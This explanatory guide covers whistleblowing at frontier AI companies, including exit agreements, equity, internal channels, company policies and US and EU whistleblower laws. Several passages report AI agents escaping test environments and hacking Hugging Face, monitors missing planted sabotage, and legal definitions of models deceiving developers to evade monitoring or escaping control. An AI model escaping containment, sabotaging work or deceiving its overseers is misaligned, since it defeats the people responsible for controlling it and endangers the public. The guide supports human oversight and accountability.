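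Scholl and his co-author suggested that people not bound by such agreements say so publicly, which would make other people's silence more informative. They took the idea from warrant canaries. A company using one posts a notice that it has never received a secret government demand for data, and removes the notice if it receives one.

Rule 21F-17 and the whistleblower statutes allow people to show such an agreement to the authorities those laws cover. California lets companies keep the amount of a severance payment confidential. This is a reasonable request, and someone leaving a company can offer to keep the amount confidential in exchange for the right to tell anyone that the agreement exists and what it forbids. At a minimum, she needs to be able to show the agreement to her lawyer, spouse, tax adviser and a future employer.

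### Equity

Equity gives the company power over departing employees in two ways. The company may claim the right to cancel their vested shares or buy them back at a low price. It may also let them keep the shares but exclude them from the sales it organises, which are often the only way to turn a private company's shares into cash.

OpenAI's rules once let it choose who could sell shares. In at least two sales, the limit was $2 million for former employees and $10 million for current staff. Fortune (2024) reported that earlier sales also penalised former employees who had joined competitors. In June 2024 the company gave current and former staff the same limits, according to Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Former employees took part in the sales of October 2025 and summer 2026.

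Contract law offers some defence against cancellation. A new promise normally needs something new in return, and shares the employee has already earned don't count. California also bars employers from withholding wages until a worker signs a release, though courts have not treated every kind of equity as wages. Neither argument helps much against exclusion from share sales, because the equity plan may never have promised a right to sell.

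Before joining, an employee should therefore read the plan and the founding documents of any company that holds the shares, as well as the offer letter. She should look for powers to cancel or repurchase vested shares, and for wording that lets the company decide who can take part in share sales. It is worth asking for a signed amendment allowing former employees to sell on the same terms as current ones, whatever they say about the company and wherever they work next. A policy announcement is weaker because the company can change it again.

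### Severance releases

In a release, a departing worker gives up the right to sue over what has happened so far, usually in exchange for a few months' pay. Courts generally enforce a release if she signed it knowingly and received something she was not already owed. It can end her claim that the company dismissed her in retaliation, so she should know what that claim is worth before she signs. A release cannot stop her from filing a complaint with a government agency.

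When an agreement restricts what a departing employee can say about the workplace, California requires the employer to tell her that she may consult a lawyer and to give her at least five business days to do so. Federal law gives workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider giving up age-discrimination claims, and seven days after signing to change their minds. An employee who is leaving should ask for a list that separates what the company already owes her, such as her last salary and vested shares, from what it is offering in exchange for her signature, so that she can see what she would get for agreeing to stay silent.

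### Compulsory arbitration

An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. It does not forbid anyone to speak, but an employee who says she was fired for speaking out gets no jury, no public court record and almost no chance of appeal.

Federal law makes most of these clauses enforceable. California tried to stop employers from requiring them, but a federal appeals court struck that law down in 2023. State law still requires basic fairness. For instance, the employer must pay the costs particular to arbitration, and the arbitrator must be able to award whatever a court could. Congress has exempted sexual harassment claims and retaliation claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which mainly protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. The second exemption may soon matter to OpenAI's staff. Walter (2026), in *OpenAI-Aktie*, reports that the company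 filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would keep AI whistleblowers' retaliation claims out of compulsory arbitration. In the meantime, some contracts let employees opt out of arbitration within the first few weeks, so an employee can check whether hers does. She can also ask the company to exempt retaliation claims. That request is not unreasonable, since Google stopped requiring its employees to arbitrate in 2019, after thousands of them walked out over its handling of sexual harassment.

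### What the main companies' terms looked like by late 2026

Anthropic had a smaller version of OpenAI's problem. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong that the company's standard severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, but said the terms had never put vested equity at risk. According to AIWI, Anthropic had begun removing the terms on June 1, told people who had signed them that they could disclose that fact, and promised not to enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

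The AI Safety Index, a scorecard from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, rates companies on whether they say publicly that their agreements cannot block safety whistleblowing. In the January 2026 edition, which AIWI cites, Anthropic received 10 out of 10, and OpenAI and Google each received 7. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba received 0.

These scores measure companies' public statements, which may differ from their contracts. On October 21, 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had left Google DeepMind in London over Google's military work, told the BBC that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior scientist who had also resigned, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it contained no exception for protected disclosures and that he had formally complained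 in September without result. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that colleagues then checked their own contracts and some found the same words. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many had signed the terms as a condition of getting the job.

On October 30 a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. A few days later Google said that the ban in new hires' contracts now ended when the job did. Existing contracts stayed as they were, and staff asked for those to change too, as NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reported.

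British law voids any term that would prevent a protected disclosure, which can be about a danger to health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. The clause should therefore not stop an employee from warning of a danger in the way the statute requires. Liguori's objection to military contracts may well fall outside the statute, in which case she could rely only on the executive's assurance.

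### What a leaver risks by not signing

Suppose an engineer earns $500,000 a year and leaves with $8 million of vested equity. Both figures are plausible for OpenAI, which advertises salaries above $500,000 for some technical roles. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, so the rest averaged roughly $8 million each.

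The company offers her three months' pay ($125,000) to sign a release with a lifetime non-disparagement clause. Her salary and unvested equity end whether or not she signs. The pre-tax amount she risks by refusing depends on the equity plan.

| What the plan allows | Vested equity if she refuses | Severance lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation, as OpenAI's 2024 exit papers threatened | She could lose all $8 million | $125,000 |
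| A $2 million sale limit, as OpenAI once set for leavers | She sells $2 million and must hold $6 million | $125,000 |
| Neither | She keeps it and can sell as others do | $125,000 |

In the first case she could lose more than 16 years' salary. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the company will cancel her shares and a court will allow it, her expected loss is $400,000 plus the severance, or about a year's pay. Most people in her position would sensibly fear the gamble more than they would fear a certain loss of that amount, because the shares are probably most of what she owns.

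With the sale limit, she would lose $3 million if the price halved before she could sell the rest, though she could also gain if it rose. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in November 2024 to $852 billion in 2026, so a former employee who had to hold her shares through that period probably made a large gain, although each share rose less than the valuation because the company issued new ones.

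Signing carries a risk too. OpenAI's agreement made anyone who broke it liable "for all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. If she signs similar terms and later publishes a harsh article about the company, it could sue her for the same $8 million. The company might well lose, and suing a safety critic would make it look terrible, but she would still have to pay for a defence and live with the uncertainty.

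Before she resigns, she can reduce the risk by selling what she is allowed to sell and having a lawyer read the equity plan. If the plan gives the company no power over vested shares, refusing to sign costs her $125,000.

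## Raising a concern inside the company

In most of the AI and technology cases that AIWI has reviewed, the person raised the concern internally first and usually went outside after that failed. An internal report quickly reaches people who can change the decision, but it can still be risky. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research finding that people who reported internally bring over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That share is high partly because far more people report internally than externally, so it does not prove that internal reports are more dangerous. It is still a good reason to see an independent lawyer before reporting, since the company's lawyers work for the company.

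### How to do it

The first step is to put the concern in writing, because people easily forget or misremember a conversation. A good memo is short, separates what the writer measured from what she predicts, and asks for something specific. The researcher whose monitors did badly on a prototype might write:

> On the prototype, our monitors missed four in ten planted acts of sabotage, compared with one in ten on the current model. I think this means we will not be able to monitor the new model, though several colleagues disagree. I ask that we not commit to the design until a second team repeats the test. Please tell me by March 20 who will decide this and what they have decided.

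If she believes the company is breaking a rule, she should name the rule, since Section 1102.5 does not protect mere disagreement about risk. The rule may be in the company's safety framework, which explains how the company manages severe risks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes, allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. If the company promises in its framework to have working monitors before release, a memo that quotes the promise probably has better legal protection than one that only calls the plan reckless.

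Next she has to choose whom to tell. It usually makes sense to start with her manager, who knows the work and may be able to fix the problem within days, unless the manager is also responsible for the deadline causing it. A safety committee can better judge a technical dispute between teams. The compliance line is a better choice if her manager has ignored her or might punish her, and the board is the usual choice for a complaint about senior executives. Section 1102.5 may not cover a concern posted in a team chat, even if posting it there feels like reporting it.

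Reporting anonymously may protect an employee less than she hopes. If only 20 people know the test results she describes, a detailed report can only have come from one of them, and anyone who heard her argue about the results in meetings will guess that she wrote it. A vague report hides her identity better, but the company may not be able to investigate it.

She also needs a record she can lawfully keep. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats taking company documents outside its systems as theft "unless protected by law", and using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. She is safest leaving the memo and the replies on company systems and keeping a private log of dates, recipients and case numbers. The log should also list the title and location of each document, but none of its technical content. If the company dismisses her, she will lose access to the documents, but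 her lawyer will know which ones to demand in court. She should ask the lawyer before copying anything, including her own memo.

An employee's deadline for an answer should depend on when the decision becomes hard to reverse. If the company will commit to the design on April 1, a reply on April 30 comes too late to influence that decision. If the deadline passes without an answer, she can send the same memo and any replies to the next person up, and tell her manager she is doing so.

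It is hard to know when to stop pressing a concern. OpenAI reasonably asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate, and adds that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. If a competent person with no stake in the release schedule has studied an employee's results and explained why they are less worrying than they look, her concern has been heard and answered. If the only reply is that the release cannot wait, nobody has addressed her evidence, and she should take the concern further.

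### What the companies promise

Of the nine companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had made a whistleblowing policy public. What outsiders know about the unpublished policies of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI comes mostly from codes of conduct and answers to the institute's surveys, including those in its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), so the entries below for these three companies rest largely on their own descriptions.

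| Company | Policy public? | Who may report | What counts | Anonymous reports | Who handles reports | Route to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Employees, interns, contractors | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Yes, and Compliance can reply | Compliance, with HR, security or legal staff | Compliance may pass a report up |
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its safety framework | Employees, board members and, it seems, outside evaluators | Breaches of the framework | Yes, through an outside service | The Responsible Scaling Officer | No separate route for complaints about executives |
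| Google DeepMind | No, only Google's code of conduct | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners | Breaches of law or the framework, other safety concerns, misleading outsiders | Yes | Board or audit committee, legal staff and HR | Yes |
| Meta | No, only a summary | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners | Much the same as Google | Yes | Legal and compliance staff | No separate route for complaints about executives |
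| xAI | No | Not stated | Breaches of law | Yes, with no stated technical safeguards | Legal and compliance staff | None stated |

OpenAI has the most detailed public policy, and it handles reports of misconduct differently from "AI safety concerns". For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, Compliance consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If it concludes that they are, it may take no further action. It may also refer the concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it.

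An employee therefore has reason to consider whether to report a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", its safety framework, as an example of a safety concern, but it counts an *intentional* violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. If she has evidence that managers knew they were breaking the framework, she should report it as misconduct and ask for an investigation.

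OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that staff can report concerns to a board member or board committee, but its policy lists neither as a recipient. When the institute asked which concerns the policy explicitly covers, OpenAI did not include misleading regulators, evaluators or the public about AI capabilities. Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their policies explicitly cover this. An OpenAI employee could still report a misleading statement that broke a law or a company policy.

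Anthropic's published policy covers suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company handles other lawbreaking and misconduct under unreleased internal policies. AIWI stresses that the public document is therefore not a complete whistleblowing policy.

In mid-2026, Meta was still writing rules for reports about catastrophic risk and breaches of its framework. It said such reports would ultimately go to an internal governance body, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. This may not reassure an employee who thinks the Chief AI Officer is releasing a model too early, since that officer would be among those receiving the report.

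The institute names Microsoft among large companies that publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, but does not grade it. Microsoft's frontier framework lets employees raise concerns about AI governance through the company's ordinary reporting channels, anonymously if they wish and with protection from retaliation.

All of these companies forbid retaliation, in varying detail. In its survey answers, xAI mentioned no penalty for managers who retaliate, no procedure for investigating retaliation and no remedy for the victim. OpenAI threatens such managers with dismissal, and may check on the person who raised the concern 30 to 45 days after closing certain kinds of case. None of the companies promises to watch for retaliation for a full year, the institute's standard. AIWI also points out that internal policies create enforceable rights only when they do so explicitly, and that at-will employment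 terms normally leave the company free to dismiss employees.

### The campaign for publication and the index

OpenAI published a three-page policy in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. According to WIN (2025), an international network of whistleblower groups, OpenAI was still the only frontier company that had published its policy when AIWI launched a campaign on July 30, 2025 asking the others to publish theirs. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the text of the appeal, argues that outsiders cannot judge a policy they have not seen, and that such policies contain no trade secrets. The Information reports that one company, which it does not name, responded by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

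Anthropic published its policy some months later. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that he was especially pleased because neither a regulator nor a scandal had forced the decision. OpenAI expanded its policy to 13 pages in January 2026. AIWI, which had sent the company comments on the old version, judged that the new one at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received AIWI's comments. Among other gaps, the new policy still offers no appeal, leaves doubts about how independent Compliance is from executives, and doesn't mention the monthly updates that California requires for the company's anonymous channel.

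In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute scored each company's policy on 29 points, drawn mostly from international standards. Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The first four did fairly well on who may report and how, but worse on investigations. Of those four, only Meta scored above zero on checking whether the system works, for example by measuring outcomes or hiring an outside auditor, and it got that credit for its training.

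These scores deserve some caution. The institute gave OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous communication, even though OpenAI's policy describes it. It gave Google a 9 for stating that its agreements cannot prevent safety whistleblowing, but Andreas Kirsch says his agreement with Google DeepMind made no exception for protected disclosures. A scorer who relies on a company's survey answers will miss such conflicts between policy and contract.

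The institute separately examined how companies have treated people who spoke up, and found that this treatment often does not match company policy. It most sharply criticized Meta, which obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach.

### Two sets of warnings at OpenAI

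Months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in summer 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes the emails, which the New York Times had seen. Executives replied that the tests needed to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes all security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting safety issues, and recognised "a need to move faster" in improving its security.

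There is evidence that closer attention would have helped, though the breach itself does not prove that the monitoring these employees wanted would have prevented it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's own technical report, which showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In late October OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the incident, flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That is a large margin, even though OpenAI presumably built the monitors knowing how the attack had unfolded, which makes the test easier.

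A formal report might not have changed anything. Under OpenAI's policy, Compliance would have asked whether the right people were making the decision and had enough information. The executives were arguably the right people, and the emails had informed them, so Compliance could have closed the case and left the tests unchanged. The policy does not require someone who is not responsible for the release date to judge whether the monitoring is good enough.

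OpenAI staff warned about security for years. They were raising concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to a November 2026 Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Five people familiar with the matter said employees took these concerns to top leaders and the board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Staff objected that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after an outsider hacked the company's internal messages.

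Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann replied that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. She said its recent actions "show that program doing its job". The company also said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories and now reviews its internal tools regularly.

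Some of this was a trade-off, since researchers work faster when they can read each other's code, and an AI company that locked everything down might lose staff and ideas. Former employees may also remember their warnings as clearer than they were. Still, Aschenbrenner's memo reached the board, the highest level for an internal concern, and the largest change that Reuters describes came about three years later, after a public disaster. Reaching the board achieves little unless directors then ask management for a plan and a date.

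### How an outsider can judge a channel

The most useful evidence is what happened to earlier reports. AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they received, what they did about them, and what share of those who reported have since left. More than half of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published some whistleblowing statistics, but none of the leading AI companies did when AIWI wrote its appeal. A low number of reports is not in itself a good sign. A George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at over 1,000 US public companies found that firms with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. At a company with thousands of employees building a risky technology, a year with no safety reports would suggest that staff don't know about the channel or don't trust it.

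In AIWI's interviews, many insiders at frontier companies did not know about or understand their employer's system for raising concerns. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about it, and a former insider said the company automatically told managers when someone took the whistleblowing training. These interviews may over-represent unhappy employees, but a company could easily run an anonymous survey on whether its staff understand the system and feel able to use it, and publish the results.

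It also matters who can overrule whom. If the person who receives a safety report answers to the executive whose deadline it threatens, and the employee cannot appeal, the channel depends on that executive's goodwill. The review of safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues found that 7 of 12 companies did not mention internal audit, a common way to have someone else check. The best sign that a channel works would be a documented case of a staff report delaying a release.

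Finally, an outsider can compare a company's account of an accident with what staff later reveal. OpenAI answered questions from Representative Greg Casar on August 31, 2026. Casar and 19 other House Democrats complained in a further letter that the answer had not mentioned the two employees' warnings about monitoring (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). A company that takes internal reports seriously would look for earlier warnings after any accident and include them in its account.

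## Reporting to a regulator: which disclosures the law protects

When a company does not answer a concern, the employee can take it to a public authority. Each whistleblower law covers only certain people, subjects and recipients, so a report that is safe to send in New York could get the same employee fired in California.

Two invented disclosures from one company make the laws easier to compare. In the first, an engineer who prepares models for release finds that the company broke a commitment in its published safety framework by launching a model without a biological-weapons test, which the framework promises for every new model. In the second, the researcher whose monitors did badly on a prototype wants to warn the authorities that the company is about to build a model nobody can monitor, a danger that breaks no rule.

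### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, imposes transparency duties on frontier developers and, through the Labor Code, protects some of their employees. Frontier developers are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

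The Act protects a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death, injury or property damage;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt;
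- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The researcher builds monitors to catch the fourth kind, so she is almost certainly covered. The engineer probably isn't, though he could argue that running the release checklist counts as managing these risks. Gantt points out that it is unclear which employees fit the definition. Someone who does safety work without a safety title can ask her manager to record those duties in writing, preferably long before any dispute.

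A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act's transparency rules. In both cases she must have reasonable cause to believe what she reports, as under Section 1102.5.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and the model contributes in one of three ways. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. Because the damage must come from a single incident,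 a model that helped with 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each might not qualify, even though the total would be $2 billion.

The researcher's worry fits the third way, and she need only show a material risk that 50 people will die. But the danger must be specific. She tested a small prototype, and the company has not yet built the model she fears, so a court might find her warning too speculative. The transparency rules define catastrophic risk in terms of models above the computing threshold, but the whistleblower rules refer to any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes. She can therefore report a dangerous model below the threshold, provided her company has trained or started to train one above it.

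A violation is usually easier to prove. Large frontier developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, so skipping a promised test breaks the law. Developers also may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Both prohibitions exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

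The researcher may also have a violation to report, because SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company manages the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. If her results show that the company is breaking a promise it made in the framework, she does not need to show that 50 lives are at risk.

SB 53 protects reports made outside the company to the attorney general or "a federal authority". It also protects internal reports to someone with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists, outside evaluators or the state's Office of Emergency Services, although any member of the public may report a critical safety incident to that office. A covered employee is safer going to the attorney general, who runs a whistleblower hotline. The attorney general may share the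 report with other parts of government, but the report is exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the attorney general must give the legislature a yearly anonymised summary of these reports.

Large frontier developers must offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or a violation. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on what it has done. It must also share each report with its officers and directors in quarterly updates, but not with an officer or director accused in that report.

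If the company retaliates, the employee can sue and recover her legal fees if she wins. She can also ask for a temporary order, such as one that keeps her in her job while the case proceeds. In deciding whether to grant it, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. For someone whose visa depends on the job, staying employed for another year may matter more than money later. SB 53 also shifts much of the burden of proof to the company. But its fines, which only the attorney general can seek, apply to breaches of the transparency rules, not to retaliation.

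### Whether SB 53 is too narrow

Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticised late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who is eligible for protection and weakened safeguards critics had wanted. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg argue that the law's threshold leaves out too many real harms, such as biased hiring and damage to children's mental health. They also note that, unlike other California whistleblower laws, SB 53 does not expressly let employees recover lost pay or compensation for distress.

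The legislature's findings in the Act partly answer this criticism. Lawmakers wanted to address serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies, and they accepted that they might need to legislate again. That explains why the Act covers few companies and perhaps why its threshold is so high, but it does not explain why the Act protects a safety tester and leaves out an engineer at the same company who has seen the same results.

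The law may protect only safety staff because they are better judges of these dangers and because protecting fewer people means fewer mistaken disclosures. This is a weak reason to exclude the engineer, since SB 53 protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company, and a mistaken report to the attorney general does a company far less harm than a mistaken leak.

The lack of damages under SB 53 matters most to an employee who, like the researcher, reports a danger but not a violation. She cannot claim under California's older whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place and which allows damages for employees who report violations. She might still argue that her dismissal violated public policy. SB 53 probably strengthens that argument, but no court has settled the point.

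### What California's older law adds

Section 1102.5 (reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024) is the better law for the release engineer. It also protects employees outside safety roles, and SB 53 expressly preserves their right to use it to report breaches of SB 53. The framework and the model's release date would probably give him reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law.

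This section protects employees even if reporting the problem was part of their job, so a California employer cannot argue that safety staff who raise concerns are only doing their work. Workers supplied by a staffing firm can often hold the company where they are placed responsible as well. An employee who wins can receive a civil penalty of up to $10,000 on top of other remedies and legal fees. The penalty alone will not deter a frontier company, since it is about a week's pay for a typical engineer at Anthropic.

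Under an exception that an employee could easily miss, the section does not stop an employer from acting against someone who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets. The engineer should therefore report that the company did not run the test, which is very unlikely to be a trade secret, and leave out how the test works. SB 53 has no trade-secret exception for covered employees.

### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

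New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, originally protected employees and contractors who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 removed these protections. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

New York workers lost less than this suggests, because the state already had a broad whistleblower law. Labor Law 740, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, covers current and former employees and individual contractors. It protects reports of anything the worker reasonably believes is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or specify how a model must cause them, so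 the researcher would be much better protected in New York than in California.

An employee can report to almost any public body, including a member of Congress. If the company retaliates, she has two years to sue for her job back, lost pay and, if the company acted wilfully, punitive damages. Threatening to report her to the immigration authorities counts as retaliation, which matters to the many AI researchers on visas. But if her suit has no basis in law or fact, the court can make her pay the company's legal fees.

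To be protected, she must also make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor would conceal the evidence or already knows and will not act. A dated memo to her manager would normally be enough to show that she tried.

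The amended RAISE Act still helps the engineer indirectly. It copies California's framework requirements, so from January 2027 a company that skips a promised test will probably be breaking New York law, and he can report that under Labor Law 740. Until then, he would have to argue that Labor Law 740 also covers a violation of California's law, or that releasing the model untested is itself a substantial and specific danger.

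Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a frontier AI law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its whistleblower section copies most of California's, including the definition of a covered employee, and adds the state's emergency management agency as a recipient of disclosures. But it gives employees no right to sue, so for that they need the older Illinois Whistleblower Act, which the new law also amends.

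The older Act already protects any employee who tells a government agency, a supervisor, an officer or a board member about a practice she believes in good faith is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger. Good faith is an easier standard to meet than reasonable cause. The older Act would protect the researcher today and might protect the engineer, if he honestly thinks the untested model poses such a danger.

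From January 2027 a new paragraph will forbid employers from punishing an employee for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the frontier law. Lawmakers did not specify who may receive the disclosure. Read literally, the paragraph would protect an engineer who told a newspaper that his company had broken the law. A judge might infer limits from the surrounding paragraphs, which all name recipients or deal with other subjects, so relying on the literal reading without legal advice would be risky.

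The Act would not help an employee report a skipped test until 2028, when large developers in Illinois must begin to publish and follow frameworks. But from 2027 a company will break the law if it falsely says it ran the test. The Act also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests but cites the wrong section, apparently by mistake. Courts will probably apply the exemption as lawmakers intended, though an employee who fears exposure could leave her name out of the report.

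Connecticut's rules took effect on October 1, 2026, with the same size thresholds as California's (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Lawyers describe their scope differently. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the law protects whistleblowers as Connecticut already defines them, along with employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks who report a danger. An article on LexBlog says it forbids developers to retaliate against *any* employee who reports such a danger. Under either reading, the law should protect the researcher if the danger is grave and specific enough.

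Connecticut also requires developers to investigate internal reports and take immediate action to eliminate dangers, according to Holland & Knight (2026). California requires a company to tell the employee what it has done about a report, but not to take any particular action.

Congress could override all of these state laws, and in March 2026 the White House was urging it to do so. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, so staff on military projects should ask a lawyer whether the law still protects them.

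### Misleading investors

Two federal laws protect people who report that a company has deceived its investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of publicly traded companies and, in many cases, employees of their contractors. The report must concern certain kinds of fraud, including securities fraud, or a violation of SEC rules. Employees can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Anyone who suffers retaliation must normally complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, a deadline that is easy to miss while negotiating severance.

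The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also applies to private companies. Whistleblowers receive 10–30% of what the government collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million, and an employee fired for reporting can recover twice her lost pay. The SEC's programme has brought in over $6.3 billion in penalties since 2010, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who is fired after telling only her manager has no claim under Dodd-Frank, even if she was planning to report to the SEC.

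The engineer could use these laws if the company told investors that it tests every model as its framework requires. Such claims will become more common as AI companies go public, because public companies must describe their risks in detail. The researcher could use these laws only if the company misled investors about its ability to monitor its models.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive and the AI Act

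The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, such as product safety and data protection. It covers far more people than SB 53. Koivula and Koch list contractors, suppliers, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. A person can report through the company's channel, to a public authority, or to both at once. The authority has three months to respond, or up to six in complex cases. An employer that punishes a person for whom the directive provides protection must prove that it had another reason.

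From August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in DATUREX's *Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons* (2024), extends the Directive to infringements of the Act. A week earlier, the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, came into force and postponed some of the Act's other rules. It moved the duties for one large group of high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

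This delay does not appear to affect Article 87. The Commission started enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on August 2 as planned, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But the delay does reduce what people can report. Until December 2027, an employee who says that a hiring system lacks the safeguards in the postponed rules is not reporting a breach of those rules.

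Dangers that break no rule are probably less common in Europe than in the United States, because the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control. If the researcher's company planned to sell its new model in Europe without properly assessing what she found, she might be able to report a breach. Timing is a problem, however, because it is unclear, according to Koivula and Koch, whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. That exemption might cover her prototype, but it would not cover the commercial model.

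The engineer's legal position depends on why the test was needed. Not every promise in a company's framework is a legal duty under EU law, but leaving out a test for biological weapons could well mean that the company failed to evaluate the model properly.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, launched its own reporting tool in November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). People with a professional connection to a provider can use it in any EU language. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which they can send documents and answer questions without giving their names. Koivula and Koch still expect the strongest protection to come from reporting through a national authority, which can pass the case on. They also warn that some countries' laws fall short of the Directive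 and that some countries may be slow to add the AI Act to theirs.

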